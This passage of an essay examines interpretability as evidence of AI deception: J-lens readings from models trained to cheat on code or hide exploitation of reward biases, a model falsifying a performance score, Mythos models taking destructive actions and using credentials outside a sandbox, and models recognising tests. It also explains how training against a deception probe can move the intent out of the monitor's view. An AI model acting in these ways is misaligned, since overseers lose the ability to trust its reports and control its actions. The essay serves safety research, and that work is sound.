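The 180 runs used only six prompts, so they are weaker evidence than runs on 180 different prompts. The figures also compare the altered model only with an untouched one. Removing the same number of unrelated directions, as Elazar and colleagues did with BERT, would show how much of the change came from general damage to the model.

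The team also examined models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, including one that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary programming requests that gave it no reason to cheat, words like "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the J-lens at the start of its answers. These words almost never appeared in a version without the bad training. The comparison is close to a minimal pair for deception, since the prompts are the same and only the models' training differs.

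Safety training weakened the signal without removing it, and some of the cheating on programming tasks persisted. A second model had learned to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23, but never appeared in the comparison model's.

However, a monitor that counted words like "fake" would treat a model that has spotted a deception, one that suspects a test and one that is itself deceiving alike. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, the lens showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection" because the model had recognised that someone was trying to deceive it. In the blackmail test, "fake" meant that the situation was staged. In the model that cheated, it seems to have referred to the model's own answer.

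Gurnee and colleagues recognise that the lens lists concepts without showing how they relate, and suggest that the model may organise them "under some richer grammar". An overseer needs to know who is deceiving whom, which is the kind of information a dependency tree gives about a sentence. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, who are also working to extend the method beyond concepts with one-token names. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, but most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's models.

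### What developers act on

This evidence has little effect on which models people use unless developers act on it. Anthropic publishes more about the internals of its models than most developers do, so its documents are a good place to look for a decision that depends on an interpretability measure.

The company does examine internal states before release. For Claude Mythos Preview, it trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way up the model, according to *White-Box Interpretability*. The autoencoder's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". In their J-lens research, Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to scenarios from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one scenario, "manipulation" appeared in the lens's output while the model was falsifying a performance score.

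Anthropic reported in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Anthropic released the model anyway, after judging its behaviour roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's. The analyses changed how Anthropic described the problem, but nothing in this account indicates that they could have stopped the release.

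Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The stated reason was behaviour in a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the estimate at "low" and referred to the company's August risk assessment.

That assessment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), bases its argument on several claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that known misalignment would probably do little harm. Evidence about internal states can support these claims through the alignment assessment, but none of the main claims requires a probe, feature or circuit to reach a set score. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

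This limitation became more pressing with Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 test scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also generated statements that it might be in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. The improvement could reflect better behaviour or better recognition of tests, and Anthropic accepts that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

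An internal measurement could help decide between these explanations. Anthropic had tried something similar with Opus 4.6. According to the system card, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's representations of being tested modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions. Anthropic could not tell whether the model behaves worse when it does not detect a test, or whether the suppressed representations also help it recognise misuse.

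For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security lists interpretability research alongside monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external tests, so interpretability research is one of several sources for an overall judgement. Such judgements can be hard to check even when the evidence is numerical. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees that the misalignment risk is still low, but complains that Anthropic doesn't say what score would have crossed its threshold for biological weapons.

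Anthropic has also delayed training for safety reasons. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that late in 2026 the company postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to better protect model weights and raise its alignment standards. The reported reasons don't include a measurement of internal states. OpenAI does track monitorability, but that concerns written reasoning.

These documents describe interpretability as evidence about a model that already exists. Developers don't appear to train two versions and keep the one with the more readable internals, though the documents don't show everything that happens inside a company. An alarming result might well delay a release.

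### Making internal measurements count

The most cautious proposals concern how developers report their findings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends stating how much of a model an analysis covered. A limited search can support the claim that "no deception circuit was found among the 10% of connections with the largest estimated effects", but not the much stronger claim that "no deception circuit exists". The review says that fully understanding a model before release may be impractical. It generally supports releasing models that meet rigorously defined practical thresholds, with stricter requirements where the stakes are high.

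A developer could go further and add an internal measurement to the training loss, as Chen and colleagues did with syntactic attention. If s(h) is a probe's deception score for the hidden state h, the loss becomes

L = L(task) + λ · s(h)

The objection is that the measurement may stop being informative. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and deceptive intent sets the first to 1 and the second to 0. A probe that reads the first number gives a score of 1. Training can reduce the score to 0 by removing the intent, or by moving it to the second number and adjusting the next layer to read it there, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. If deception helps with the task, L(task) favours moving the intent over removing it.

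Rewarding syntactic attention hardly changed the grammar of Chen and colleagues' models, so training can change a structure with little effect on the behaviour it normally accompanies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns of an "interpretability arms race", in which better tools create pressure for models to become harder to inspect. Weight-sparse training avoids part of this problem because it restricts all of a model's connections instead of targeting one measurement, but it still takes far too much compute for the largest models.

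Gurnee and colleagues took a less direct approach, interrupting Claude Haiku 4.5 during 10,000 tasks to ask it to reflect on its principles. They trained it only on suitable reflections, then tested it without interruptions. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a test of whether it would admit that an agent had fabricated a software bug. Words like "ethical" and "honestly" had become more common in its J-space, and removing 176 directions for such words raised the score to 0.22.

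On a second test, in which the model's instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, training lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.05. Removing the relevant directions raised the trained model's score to 0.23, but it also raised the untrained model's score to 0.48. The gap between the two models shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the improvement came from something the researchers had not identified. The training also makes monitoring harder, because if "honest" appears in the J-lens after a developer trained the model to talk about honesty, and because of that training, an overseer can't take the word alone as a sign that the model is being honest.

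Choosing between finished models puts less pressure on a measurement than training against it. Suppose a developer has ten candidates whose true levels of deception vary as much as the errors in measuring them, and both are normally distributed. On average, the candidate with the lowest measured level will appear 2.2 standard deviations of the true levels less deceptive than the mean, but will actually be about 1.1 less deceptive. Selection therefore helps, but the measurement overstates the chosen model's advantage by about a factor of two.

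A second measurement that has independent errors and played no part in the choice would give the right figure on average. OpenAI follows a similar principle when it hides the chain of thought from its graders. But if developers keep retraining a model until it passes the second measurement, they are selecting for that score too, and it is no longer independent.
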